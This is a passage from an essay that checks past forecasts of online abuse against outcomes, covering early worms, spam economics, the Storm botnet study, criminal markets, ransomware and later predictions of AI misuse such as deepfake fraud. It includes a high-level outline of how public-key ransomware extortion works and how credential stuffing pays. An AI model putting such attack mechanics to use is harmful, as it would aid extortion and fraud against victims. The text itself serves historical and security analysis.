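| 1999–2001 | 6 (Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Klez, Code Red, Nimda, SirCam) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2003–2004 | 7 (SoBig, Slammer, Swen, Mimail, Yaha, MyDoom, Sasser) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2007–2017 | 4 (Storm, Conficker, WannaCry, NotPetya) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The shift towards money is probably real, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The earliest and latest periods together contain ten worms. Three of them, all in the latest period, were released for money. If motive were unrelated to date, this would happen one time in 30. But if one of the three early worms with unknown motives was also released for money, a split at least as lopsided would happen about one time in eight. Halstead and Righetti think this unlikely because they see no obvious way those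 worms could have made money. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has identified the people who released them.

The choice of worms is a bigger problem. The list includes only worms that someone publicly claimed had caused more than $800 million in damage, and such claims were often very unreliable. Witnesses and sources at one congressional hearing in November 2003 put the cost of SoBig at from $500 million to $30 billion. Melissa's author admitted in a plea agreement to more than $80 million in damage, but the worm made the list on a claim of over $1 billion. Neither worm would qualify on the lower figures. Blaster, which Healey includes among the worms that disrupted the early internet, isn't on the list.

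Many of the largest early damage estimates came from a security company, Mi2g, which did not publish its methods and stood to gain from the attention. By its figures, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. The FBI helped to run a survey of American organisations, which found that losses from computer crime grew 1.6-fold over the same years. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. Healey still repeats Johansmeyer's total of more than $250 billion for the worms of 1999 to 2004, although Johansmeyer himself has warned that nobody can verify the underlying figures.

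### A list of suspects from 2003

In October 2003, nine months after Slammer, Weaver and colleagues listed the kinds of people who might release a worm and what each would want. Most forecasts at the time described only techniques, so this one is worth checking against what happened.

| Expected motive | Among the 17 worms |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | Possible for ILOVEYOU, which Weaver and colleagues put here |
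| Pride and power | Probably ILOVEYOU and Sasser |
| Gaining an edge over competitors or manipulating markets | No known case |
| Extortion and other crime | Mimail, Storm, Conficker and WannaCry |
| A lone protester like the Unabomber | No known case |
| Political protest | Yaha, which had come before the forecast |
| Terrorism | No known case |
| War between states | NotPetya |

Weaver and colleagues predicted some details very well. They wrote that an attacker could encrypt data for extortion, which WannaCry did 14 years later. They also expected worms to appeal most to countries with little internet infrastructure of their own, since a worm could not do much damage at home. That description fits North Korea well, although Weaver and colleagues had war in mind and North Korea apparently wanted money. It does not fit Russia, which had many computers at risk and lost some of them.

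The list of motives is so broad, though, that almost any attacker would have fit it. Weaver and colleagues called it representative and did not say which motives were more likely. A company using it in 2003 to decide whom to defend against would have had no reason to worry more about spammers than about terrorists.

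## How spam, fraud and ransomware became businesses

Spam had existed for 25 years when Weaver and colleagues drew up that list. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed about 400 ARPANET users to invite them to demonstrations of the company's new computers. The network's military managers objected that advertising broke the rules. Thuerk later said the mailing had sold millions of dollars' worth of machines.

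If that is right, spam made money from the start, only three years after Postel's memo on junk mail, which did not mention advertisers. Hardly anyone copied Thuerk, probably because few other companies had anything to sell to computer researchers and because the network's owner could disconnect anyone who tried.

Neither obstacle lasted long into the 1990s. In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement about the US green card lottery to more than 5,500 message boards on Usenet, an early worldwide discussion system. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this as the internet's first major spam event. In their book that year, *How to Make a Fortune on the Information Superhighway*, the lawyers argued that entrepreneurs need not respect the customs of the people already online, and other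 advertisers went on to ignore those customs too. In 1995 private carriers took over the internet's backbone, and spam spread as millions of new users arrived.

Spam was attractive because it was cheap. Posting a paper advertisement to a million people cost at least $250,000, while a spammer for hire charged a little under $80 to email a million, according to figures collected in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). At that price an advertiser could make money even if almost nobody replied.

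Defenders began refusing mail from computers known to send spam, much as Postel had proposed. Spammers responded by using botnets, networks of hijacked computers that had no record of sending spam. When filters started to look for repeated text, spammers varied each message and sent more of them. By 2008 they were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day.

By 2003, 36 US states had passed laws against spam. Congress then overrode most of them with the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies send unsolicited advertisements as long as recipients could opt out. The email security company MX Logic found that 97% of spam in 2004 broke the new law. Congressman Ed Markey made the best forecast in the debate. He wanted the law to cover mobile phones in advance "to avoid having the same mess created". Congress left his proposal out, and spam did spread to text messages.

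### "Two years from now, spam will be solved"

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, promised at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved by 2006, as CBS News reported in *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. Two days later, in Cairo, he shortened the deadline. "In the next 18 months, spam will no longer be a serious problem," he said, according to AFP's *Bill Gates says spam will no longer be serious problem by mid-2005* (2004).

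Gates wanted to make strangers prove that their email was worth reading, and described several ways to do it. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was quick for a few messages but far too slow for millions. He thought a third method, charging money, would win in the long run. Recipients would set a price for mail from strangers and collect it only if the message turned out to be junk.

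Gates's forecast has a date, but "solved" could mean several things. In Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, a Microsoft spokesman made the softer claim that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and be "almost an afterthought". Measured by the share of email that is spam, the forecast was badly wrong. The share was around 60% when Gates spoke. By 2009 Microsoft put it at 97%, as the security blogger Graham Cluley reported in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. Today it is nearly half.

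Gates's prediction holds up much better if it is judged by how much spam people saw. In the spring of 2008, Kanich and his co-authors had a botnet send its pharmacy advertisements to test accounts they had set up. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail, which Microsoft owned. This was one campaign over a few weeks, and other spam may have got through more often. But for many users, spam had more or less stopped being a concern, perhaps two years later than Gates had predicted.

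Gates was wrong about the method, because it was mainly filters that kept spam out of inboxes, and hardly anyone ever paid postage on email. His plan also assumed that spammers would use their own computers and money to send messages. Once they were using hijacked computers, those machines could have done the calculations, and the owners would have received the bills.

### What 350 million emails earned

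Until 2008 nobody outside the trade knew how many people bought anything from spam. Joshua Corman of IBM had said that the Storm botnet alone was making "millions and millions of dollars every day" from it. Storm was the network of hijacked computers that the worm of 2007 had built. Kanich and colleagues could find no data for or against his claim, and concluded that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer". They managed this without sending any extra spam:

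1. Storm's operators did not contact their mailing computers directly. They passed instructions through other hijacked machines, called proxies.
2. The researchers deliberately infected some computers of their own, and eight of these became proxies.
3. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign passed through, the researchers' software replaced the links to the pharmacy with links to a copy they had built.
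4. The copy logged each visitor. Anyone who clicked on "Checkout" got an error message, and the researchers counted the attempt as a sale.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | All |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail system (estimate) | 82.7 million | About 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Sales | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

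All but one of the 28 customers wanted "male-enhancement" products. Their orders came to $2,731.88 over 26 days, or about $105 a day. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign probably brought in about $7,000 a day (105 ÷ 0.015). The campaign ran on only 19 of the 26 days, so its estimated revenue on those days averaged about $9,500. Kanich and his co-authors multiplied the higher figure by 365 to get about $3.5 million a year. If the campaign had continued to run on the same share of days, the total would have been nearer $2.6 million.

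These estimates are rough. With only 28 sales, chance alone could easily have put the daily figure anywhere from about $4,700 to $10,000. Some of the 28 buyers might not have completed their orders. But Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, said in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011) that real spammers changed their web addresses much faster than his team did, so blacklists had probably blocked some of the team's customers. Even so, at $7,000 a day the campaign would have needed almost five months to earn $1 million. Storm had other campaigns, but they would have had to be far more lucrative for Corman to be right.

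The study also suggests that margins were thin. The campaign's revenue was about $7.86 per million emails. Online pharmacies seem to have paid the people who brought them customers about half of each sale, or roughly $3.93 per million emails, while a spammer for hire would have charged $80. Anyone who rented Storm at that price to sell these pills would have lost a lot of money. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves, and that their main cost was the pay of two or three good programmers. Gates's instinct about postage therefore looks economically sound, since a charge of one cent per thousand emails would have exceeded the campaign's revenue.

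Spam was much better at infecting computers than at selling pills. The researchers also changed the links in emails that promised an electronic postcard but delivered Storm, so that they led to a harmless program instead. About one in 265,000 of these emails led someone to run the program, a success rate nearly 50 times the pharmacy's. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers to the botnet every day, so Storm's owners had a harder time finding uses for infected computers than getting more of them.

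### Buying the parts of a crime

*The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) dates the start of online crime as a serious industry to about 2004. Before that, they write, electronic fraud was largely a cottage industry. Criminals then began to specialise and trade with each other. One person collected bank passwords and card numbers and sold them to an anonymous broker, who sold them to a "cashier", who took the money out and laundered it.

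Security researchers were a little late to notice that online crime had become a business. Savage recalls that he, Geoff Voelker and Vern Paxson, who had helped write the 2002 forecast of very fast worms, spent years working on worms and floods of traffic. They had plenty of technical success, but in 2006 they realized that the world wasn't getting any safer. By then criminals were openly trading stolen accounts, card numbers and mailing lists in chat rooms. Savage was reading a history of the war on drugs at the time, and saw that his own field knew as little about its opponents' business as drug enforcers had known about the drug trade. The group published its first study of the chat rooms in 2007. Savage now calls it shallow and says it got quite a bit wrong, so early descriptions of these markets call for some caution.

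Specialisation let criminals buy skills instead of learning them. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a 2014 paper by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, reports that the going rate for infected computers in rich countries was $100 to $180 per thousand. Someone with $1,000 and no technical ability could buy about 5,500 to 10,000 of them. A forecaster who counted only the people able to write a worm like Storm would have missed these customers.

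But access to computers and passwords was worth surprisingly little. Stolen bank details sold for less than a penny per dollar in the account. Herley attributes the low price to the difficulty of getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief first sends the money to a "money mule", often someone who has answered an advertisement for easy work and doesn't know the money is stolen. The mule then forwards it through a service such as Western Union, in a transfer that can't be reversed. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. Each mule can be used for only one or two thefts. The number of mules therefore limited the amount of theft, and stealing another million passwords would have made little difference.

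Online criminals made less money than most people thought. The UK Ministry of Defence requested *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) after sceptics complained that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. According to Herley, who draws on its figures, a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying to remove viruses they don't have, brought in $97 million worldwide. Spammers worldwide probably took in tens of millions of dollars a year, while companies and individuals spent billions defending against them. Criminal income is therefore a poor measure of harm, although it is a good indication of how many people will want to join in.

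### Ransom notes with no safe way to collect

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment to release it. It seems not to need mules, brokers or buyers, because the victim pays the criminal directly, but it still took about 25 years to become a big business.

In December 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk in the post, presented as information about AIDS. It also held a program that, after the computer restarted many times, scrambled the names of the files and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. Police arrested the sender, Joseph Popp. He faced 11 counts of blackmail, but the court found him unfit to stand trial, according to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*. Eddy Willems, a Belgian security specialist who examined one of the disks, says in CIO Africa's *A history of ransomware*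 that he never thought ransomware would become such a trend.

Popp's scheme had a technical flaw and a commercial one. The program contained the key that unscrambled the files, so an expert could extract it and share it with every victim. Victims also had to mail their payments to an address that police could watch.

Two researchers at Columbia University, Adam Young and Moti Yung, solved the technical problem and presented their solution at a security conference in 1996. They used public-key encryption, in which anyone who has the public key can lock data but only the holder of a separate private key can unlock it. Communications of the ACM's *Cryptovirology*, an account they wrote in 2017, describes how the attack works:

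1. The attacker makes a pair of keys, puts the public one in the virus and keeps the private one.
2. On each victim's computer the virus makes up a new random key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The virus encrypts the random key with the attacker's public key and erases the original.
4. The victim sends the attacker a payment, along with the encrypted random key.
5. The attacker decrypts the random key with the private key and sends it back, and the victim can recover the files.

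Taking the virus apart no longer helps, because the private key was never in it. Victims can't help each other either, since each has a different random key. Modern ransomware works essentially the same way.

Young and Yung also saw that the attacker should ask for electronic money. A few companies were trying out digital cash in the mid-1990s, but hardly anyone had any, so Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* is only slightly wrong to say that such money did not yet exist. A criminal who followed the paper's instructions in 1996 could have encrypted files so that victims could not recover them without the key, but almost none of the victims could have paid in electronic money.

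| Year | Event | Years since the 1996 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, becomes publicly available | 8 |
| 2008 | A version of the Gpcode virus encrypts files using a strong public key | 12 |
| 2009 | Bitcoin starts | 13 |
| 2013 | CryptoLocker, the first very successful ransomware of the modern kind, takes payment in bitcoin | 17 |
| 2016 | A Hollywood hospital pays $17,000 in bitcoin to get its files back | 20 |
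| 2017 | Ransomware earns criminals an estimated $1 billion a year | 21 |

Gpcode suggests that early ransomware lacked a good way to collect payment. Its author had a sound version of the 1996 method a year before bitcoin existed, yet this kind of ransomware stayed rare. Kaspersky calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", cruder programs that only locked the screen, often until the victim sent an expensive text message. Criminals evidently wanted to extort money from computer users and used whatever means of payment they could find.

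Bitcoin probably explains only part of ransomware's growth. CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid vouchers, and by 2013 criminals could use existing botnets to deliver it. People also kept far more of their work and photographs on computers than in 1996. Nobody can say how large ransomware would have become with vouchers alone, but a business worth $1 billion a year would have been hard to run on them because the companies that issue vouchers can block them.

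Young and Yung remember being mostly dismissed. When they gave talks, some listeners accepted that the threat was real. Others said the attack was pointless because it gained the attacker no more than deleting the hard drive would, and others that no victim would ever pay. After they published a book about it in 2004, someone who had written several books on viruses called it of "little practical use" to people seriously studying malicious software. Young and Yung blame a general resistance to new ideas, and accuse security companies of waiting for attacks before discussing defences.

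Young and Yung are right to complain about the listeners who said that nobody would pay, which turned out to be completely wrong. They are less fair to the reviewer, whose review they say amounted to telling the public not to worry about ransomware. In 2004, someone who fought viruses for a living had more urgent things to read about. Young and Yung's forecast also had no date, and they could not have worked one out from the cryptography, because the date depended on when ordinary people would be able to send money that no bank could trace or take back. A reader in 1996 who asked what the attack still lacked could have watched for such a payment method, and would have had about four years' warning between the start of bitcoin and CryptoLocker. Regular backups, the main defence that Young and Yung recommended, would have been worth having in any case.

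### Why most vulnerable people are left alone

In one survey 20% of people said they had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Nothing like 20% of people have their accounts emptied each year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, set out to explain the gap. Security specialists usually say that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. That is true for someone with a determined personal enemy, but the internet had about two billion users and nowhere near two billion attackers. Most criminals attack people in bulk, so an attack has to pay on average. In a simplified form, their equation is:

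profit = (1 − *s*) × *N* × *p* × *G* − *C*

Here *N* is the number of people attacked, *p* is the share for whom the attack works, *G* is the average gain from each of them, *s* is the chance that a bank or other company blocks or reverses the theft, and *C* is the total cost.

Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 to attack a million people, the attack works on one in 10,000, and each victim has $300 to steal. Without fraud checks, the criminal takes $30,000 and profits by $25,000. If banks stop nine thefts in ten, the criminal takes $3,000, loses $2,000 overall, and presumably gives up. The 100 people who would have fallen for the attack are then safe, even though they did nothing to protect themselves.

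Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning to a bank account that holds $100 and has the name of the owner's dog as its password. They suppose that 1% of people choose such a password, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then succeeds on one person in a million. If 100 criminals attack the same million people this way, they all get into the same account and share the $100, so each can expect to earn $1.

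A criminal could try to pick out the good victims first, but that is expensive too. At $80 per million, sending 350 million spam emails costs $28,000. At $20 an hour, the same money buys an hour of work on each of 1,400 people, so the careful attacker has to earn 250,000 times as much per target to match the spammer. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that this can pay only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can see who they are. His later article calculates how visible they have to be. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the criminal must find a sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it.

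The argument is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that start from the number of vulnerable people, but it has limits, some of which Florêncio and Herley state themselves. They leave out attackers who want fame, revenge or amusement, including many of the people who released worms before 2005. They also leave out spies and anyone after one particular victim, and they consider only private individuals, not companies.

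Florêncio and Herley's argument has also failed in places where they expected it to hold. They thought it would rarely pay to try passwords stolen from one website on another. They supposed that 1% of 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords would also open the owner's bank account, and that the thief could work out the bank username for 1% of those, which left a one-in-ten chance of getting into a single account. Criminals now try stolen passwords on other sites routinely and on an enormous scale, a practice called credential stuffing. Many websites use an email address as the username, so the thief doesn't have to work it out, and the expected yield rises from 0.1 accounts to 10. The 1% estimate for reused passwords also looks low, since Florêncio and Herley themselves describe password reuse as almost universal. Their conclusion depended on guessed rates that could change by a factor of 100 when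 criminals chose a different kind of account.

Ransomware changed two other terms in the equation. A bitcoin payment can't be reversed, so *s* fell to almost nothing for anyone who paid that way. Ransomware also raised *G*, because a criminal who locks up a hospital's appointment system doesn't need to find a buyer for it when the hospital can't work without it. Herley had valued a hijacked computer by what a criminal could do with it or sell it for, and even in rich countries one sold for only 10 to 18 cents. His 2014 article mentions ransomware in one sentence, as "another possible strategy" that works best on people without good backups, although CryptoLocker had appeared the year before and the article's main point was that criminals struggled to turn access into money. Extortion on a huge scale could still fail as a business, as WannaCry's tiny income showed in 2017.

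## Forecasts of AI misuse made from 2018 to 2024, and their outcomes

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is probably the best-known early forecast of AI misuse. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI. Herley had argued in 2010 that carefully tailored attacks rarely pay, because each victim takes up too much of the criminal's time. The 2018 paper used that argument to predict what would happen once software could do the work.

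### Nineteen scenarios from 2018

Their main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a message for one particular person, often posing as a friend or colleague. A criminal who spent an hour researching each target, at $20 an hour, had to earn 250,000 times as much per target as a spammer. If an AI model could do the same research for one cent, the criminal would have to earn only 125 times as much.

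Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years (by February 2023). They wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and might not come about even if technically possible, and they gave no probabilities. Judging the scenarios as forecasts is therefore a little unfair, but the paper's subtitle begins with "Forecasting", and most of the scenarios are specific enough to check.

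*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, provides much of the evidence. It covers 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024, so its data start almost exactly when the five years ended. *AI Crime* (Maras, 2026) adds that criminals have used commercial chatbots to write scripts for investment frauds that begin by winning the victim's trust. The table covers the scenarios until the end of 2024, nearly two years after the five-year period ended. "No known case" means that no clear case became public.

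| Scenario | Verdict | Evidence to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | | |
| Personalised scams, chatbots that win people's trust, and eventually fake faces on video calls | Happened | A cloned voice in 2019, a faked video call by early 2024 |
| Automatic discovery of software flaws for use in attacks | No known case | Researchers did it, mainly for defence |
| Automated hacking that adapts to the defender | No known case | Marchal and colleagues recorded three uses of AI in cyberattacks, all to scale up or personalise them |
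| Bots that overwhelm a website by behaving like human visitors | No known case | Ordinary bots were good enough |
| Automated payment handling and chats with ransomware victims | No known case | Criminals had people to do this |
| Choosing victims by their estimated wealth and willingness to pay | Can't tell | Victims would not see it |
| Poisoning the data that AI systems learn from | Partly | Artists had a tool for protecting their work this way |
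| Copying a company's AI model by questioning it | No known case | Researchers showed that parts of it were possible |
| **Physical** | | |
| Terrorists using commercial drones or driverless cars | No known case | Islamic State had used drones, but people flew them |
| Weapons that replace skill, such as self-aiming rifles | No known case | None by an unskilled attacker |
| One person attacking with many autonomous drones | No known case | None |
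| Swarms of cooperating robots | No known case | None by criminals or terrorists |
| Attackers further away in time and space | Partly | In 2020 a remote-controlled gun, reportedly aimed with the help of AI, killed an Iranian nuclear scientist |
| **Political** | | |
| Automated state surveillance to suppress dissent | Happened | China was already doing this in Xinjiang |
| Realistic fake video and audio of leaders | Happened | A fake President Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender in March 2022 |
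| Disinformation personalised for voters in swing districts | Partly | A handful of campaigns used AI for personalised calls and messages |
| Finding influential people to bribe or mislead | Can't tell | It would leave little public trace |
| Flooding channels with false or distracting material | Partly | AI content farms did this, mostly to make money |
| Manipulating what platforms show their users | Happened | Facebook had altered users' feeds in an experiment published in 2014 |

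Four of the 19 scenarios happened, four partly happened, nine have no known case, and two cannot be judged. Two of the four that happened, surveillance and the manipulation of feeds, had begun before February 2018. The other two are clear forecasting successes, and both involve imitating people. In 2019, an insurer reported that criminals had used a cloned voice to defraud a British energy company of about $243,000. Impersonation on video calls came roughly a year after the five-year forecast period ended.

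Judgments about the forecasts of digital attacks have become outdated fastest. AI models have become far better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and in 2025 attackers began using them for much more of the work of hacking.

The forecasts of physical attacks were the least accurate. Brundage and colleagues saw few obstacles to a moderately talented attacker who wanted to do a lot of physical harm with robots. If they were right, such attacks were rare because few people wanted to carry them out. They did consider willingness to attack, which most early forecasters of network abuse had ignored. They suggested that AI would increase it by making attackers more anonymous and by sparing them the sight of their victims. Their evidence for the second effect was that military drone operators, who do watch their victims, often suffer from post-traumatic stress. That is a reasonable basis for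 a guess, but it doesn't show how many people would attack if they didn't have to see their victims.

One of the short stories illustrating the scenarios describes ransomware called WannaLaugh, which organised criminals equip with dozens of exploits that AI has found. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people each pay €300 in bitcoin. Even 20 million payments would total €6 billion. WannaCry, which had appeared nine months earlier and evidently inspired the name, earned a tiny fraction of that. The story assumes that criminals want the largest possible outbreak, but Conficker's owners had found that a huge botnet attracted too much attention to be usable.

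Brundage and colleagues also expected AI-enabled attacks to be especially effective, finely targeted, hard to trace and likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. In nearly nine out of ten of the cases from 2023 and 2024, however, people used what the AI tools could do rather than exploiting weaknesses in them. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems outside research, the artists' tool and a chatbot without the usual restrictions, and neither was a serious crime. Only a handful of cases were finely targeted.

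Some of these forecasts were hard to resolve. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a computer security conference, believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Although the forecast had a deadline and an apparently simple condition, nobody could have said with confidence whether it came true, because a phishing email written by software looks much like one written by a person.

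### University College London's ranking of future crimes

In February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government met for two days at a workshop run by University College London (UCL). They rated crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years, and UCL published the ranking in 2020. The method had four steps:

1. Small groups judged each crime on four scales: harm to victims, benefit to the criminal, feasibility, and difficulty of stopping it.
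2. For each scale, a group placed the crimes on a grid of seven columns, running from least to most worrying. The columns held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes, so most had to go near the middle.
3. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and adjusted the four scales so that they were comparable.
4. They gave each crime the lower of two totals.

severity = min(feasibility + difficulty of stopping it, harm + benefit to the criminal)

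Using the lower total as the score keeps a crime from ranking high if it is catastrophic but nearly impossible, or easy but trivial. A crime with 2 for feasibility and 1 for difficulty (a total of 3), but −1 for harm and 0 for benefit (a total of −1), would score −1. The method can't show how likely any crime is, because a group must put something in the grid's worst column even if it thinks all the crimes are minor.

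The delegates ranked audio and video impersonation as the top crime, and that choice proved sound. They expected criminals to pose as relatives on video calls, request access to secure systems by phone, and fake videos of public figures. Marchal and colleagues later found that impersonation accounted for 22 of the 45 uses of AI in fraud that they recorded. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call on which the other participants appeared to be colleagues but were fakes.

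Three of the other five crimes in the top group have occurred in some form. Tailored phishing and AI-written fake news both appeared. Criminals also blackmailed people with fake sexual images, though the delegates had mainly imagined AI searching huge collections of private data for secrets. Nobody is known to have used a driverless car as a weapon or caused a blackout by attacking an AI system that controlled a power grid, but both could still happen before the 15-year forecast period ends in 2034.

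The delegates put six crimes in the bottom group: exploiting biases in algorithms, small burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, and forgery. The burglar robots, which were expected to enter homes through letterboxes and cat flaps, have not become a known problem. Forgery ranked last, mainly because a fake painting would have to fool a gallery or auction house. That judgement was sound for paintings, but people soon used AI to imitate books and sold the imitations on Amazon without having to fool an expert.

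Stalking ranked low because the delegates thought it could not operate at a meaningful scale when each offender pursues one person, though they knew it could be terrible for the victim. But a tool can spread widely even if each user has only one victim. The same reasoning would have given a low rank to apps that turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude, and the ranking included no crime of that kind.

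*The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the UCL centre that ran the workshop, argues that completely new types of crime very rarely appear. Criminals mostly find new ways to commit old ones. Theft using a cloned voice, for example, is still fraud. The claim is partly true by definition, because the paper counts something as a crime only if the law already does. It gives the use of AI to make intimate images without consent as an example of harmful behaviour that the law may not yet cover.

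### GPT-2's staged release

In the same month as the UCL workshop, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. OpenAI initially withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts. These forecasts were about particular uses, but OpenAI did not say how likely those uses were or how soon they would occur.

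OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its account of the release, explains that the delays were meant to allow time to study risks and benefits between versions. But by August 2019, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported a test in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from the New York Times.

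OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported what it and its partners had found:

- **Credibility.** Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release it.
- **Extremism.** Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 further training and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
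- **Detection.** OpenAI's detector was right about 95% of the time, which it judged too low for the detector to be used alone.
- **Misuse.** OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 human-written ones, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written.

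The staged release probably did not cause the lack of misuse. If holding back the full model had stopped spammers and propagandists, they should have rushed to use it when it was released in November 2019, and there is little sign that they did. OpenAI suggested a better explanation at the time, that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent. It also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and machine-written spam would have been easy to miss.

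By 2023, after much better models had arrived, people were doing all four of the things OpenAI had feared. The forecast was right about the uses but about four years early, if it referred to GPT-2 itself. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and co-wrote the 2018 scenarios, came to a similar view. He compares forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can have the right idea but still has little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

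Researchers at Cornell University, who had run the credibility tests, wrote for Brookings that GPT-2 could greatly increase the volume of media noise, until citizens stopped listening. Readers in their experiments had believed GPT-2's articles even after noticing errors in them. The first half of the forecast came true with later models, as websites full of machine-written articles multiplied. It is much harder to establish whether this made citizens stop listening.

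### What people did with generative AI in 2023 and 2024

Marchal and colleagues sorted their 191 cases by the goals of the people involved. A case could involve several methods, such as impersonating someone and running fake accounts, so the table covers 249 uses of a method.

| Goal | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 66 | 26.5% |
| Making money from products and services | 51 | 20.5% |
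| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% |
| Research and demonstrations | 37 | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% |
| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | 1.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% |
| Everything else | 27 | 10.8% |

Influencing opinion was the most common single goal, which supports the forecasters who worried about politics. But the two commercial goals together accounted for 96 of the uses, or 39%. Most of the misuse took little technical skill, and most of the methods were older than AI. Some misuse, such as filling Amazon with poor guidebooks, was legal and did not break the tools' rules.

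Sexual images made up 31 of the 249 uses, about one in eight. Nine of the 31 involved children. People made the images of adults mainly to sell them or to sell a service that "undresses" photographs. Harassment was the second most common purpose. All the victims in the harassment cases that used sexual images were female, and the perpetrators included high-school students who made fake nudes of their classmates.

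The word "deepfake", which now means a realistic AI-made fake of a real person, became common in late 2017, when Reddit users began putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. This gave forecasters an unusually clear warning of sexual misuse. Brundage and colleagues were finishing their report at the time and added a paragraph that treated the videos as an early sign that people might soon be unable to trust video evidence, but did not mention the women in them. None of the report's 19 scenarios involves sexual images. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornography.

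The 96% and one-in-eight figures differ so much because Deeptrace counted videos, while Marchal and colleagues counted news stories. One pornographic website can hold thousands of videos, but a thousand similar videos might produce only one news story. Neither figure measures harm, but together they make it hard to defend a list of 19 likely abuses that leaves out sexual images.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the news stories are a skewed sample in other ways too. Journalists prefer sensational cases, so the impersonation of a president gets more coverage than a fake invoice. Companies often keep attacks private, and a criminal who uses AI to disguise malicious code may never be noticed. The 1.2% figure for cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence that such attacks were rare. The researchers' employer also sells generative AI, though the results do not seem to flatter the industry.

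AI misuse has continued to grow most clearly in fraud and sexual abuse. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes research with the Alan Turing Institute that found criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime and child sexual abuse material.

### The 2024 elections

Warnings about AI and elections peaked in early 2024. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". The Associated Press wrote that AI could transform American elections and perhaps threaten democracy. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) quotes that line as an example of press panic and argues that people's appetite for gossip was the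 bigger problem.

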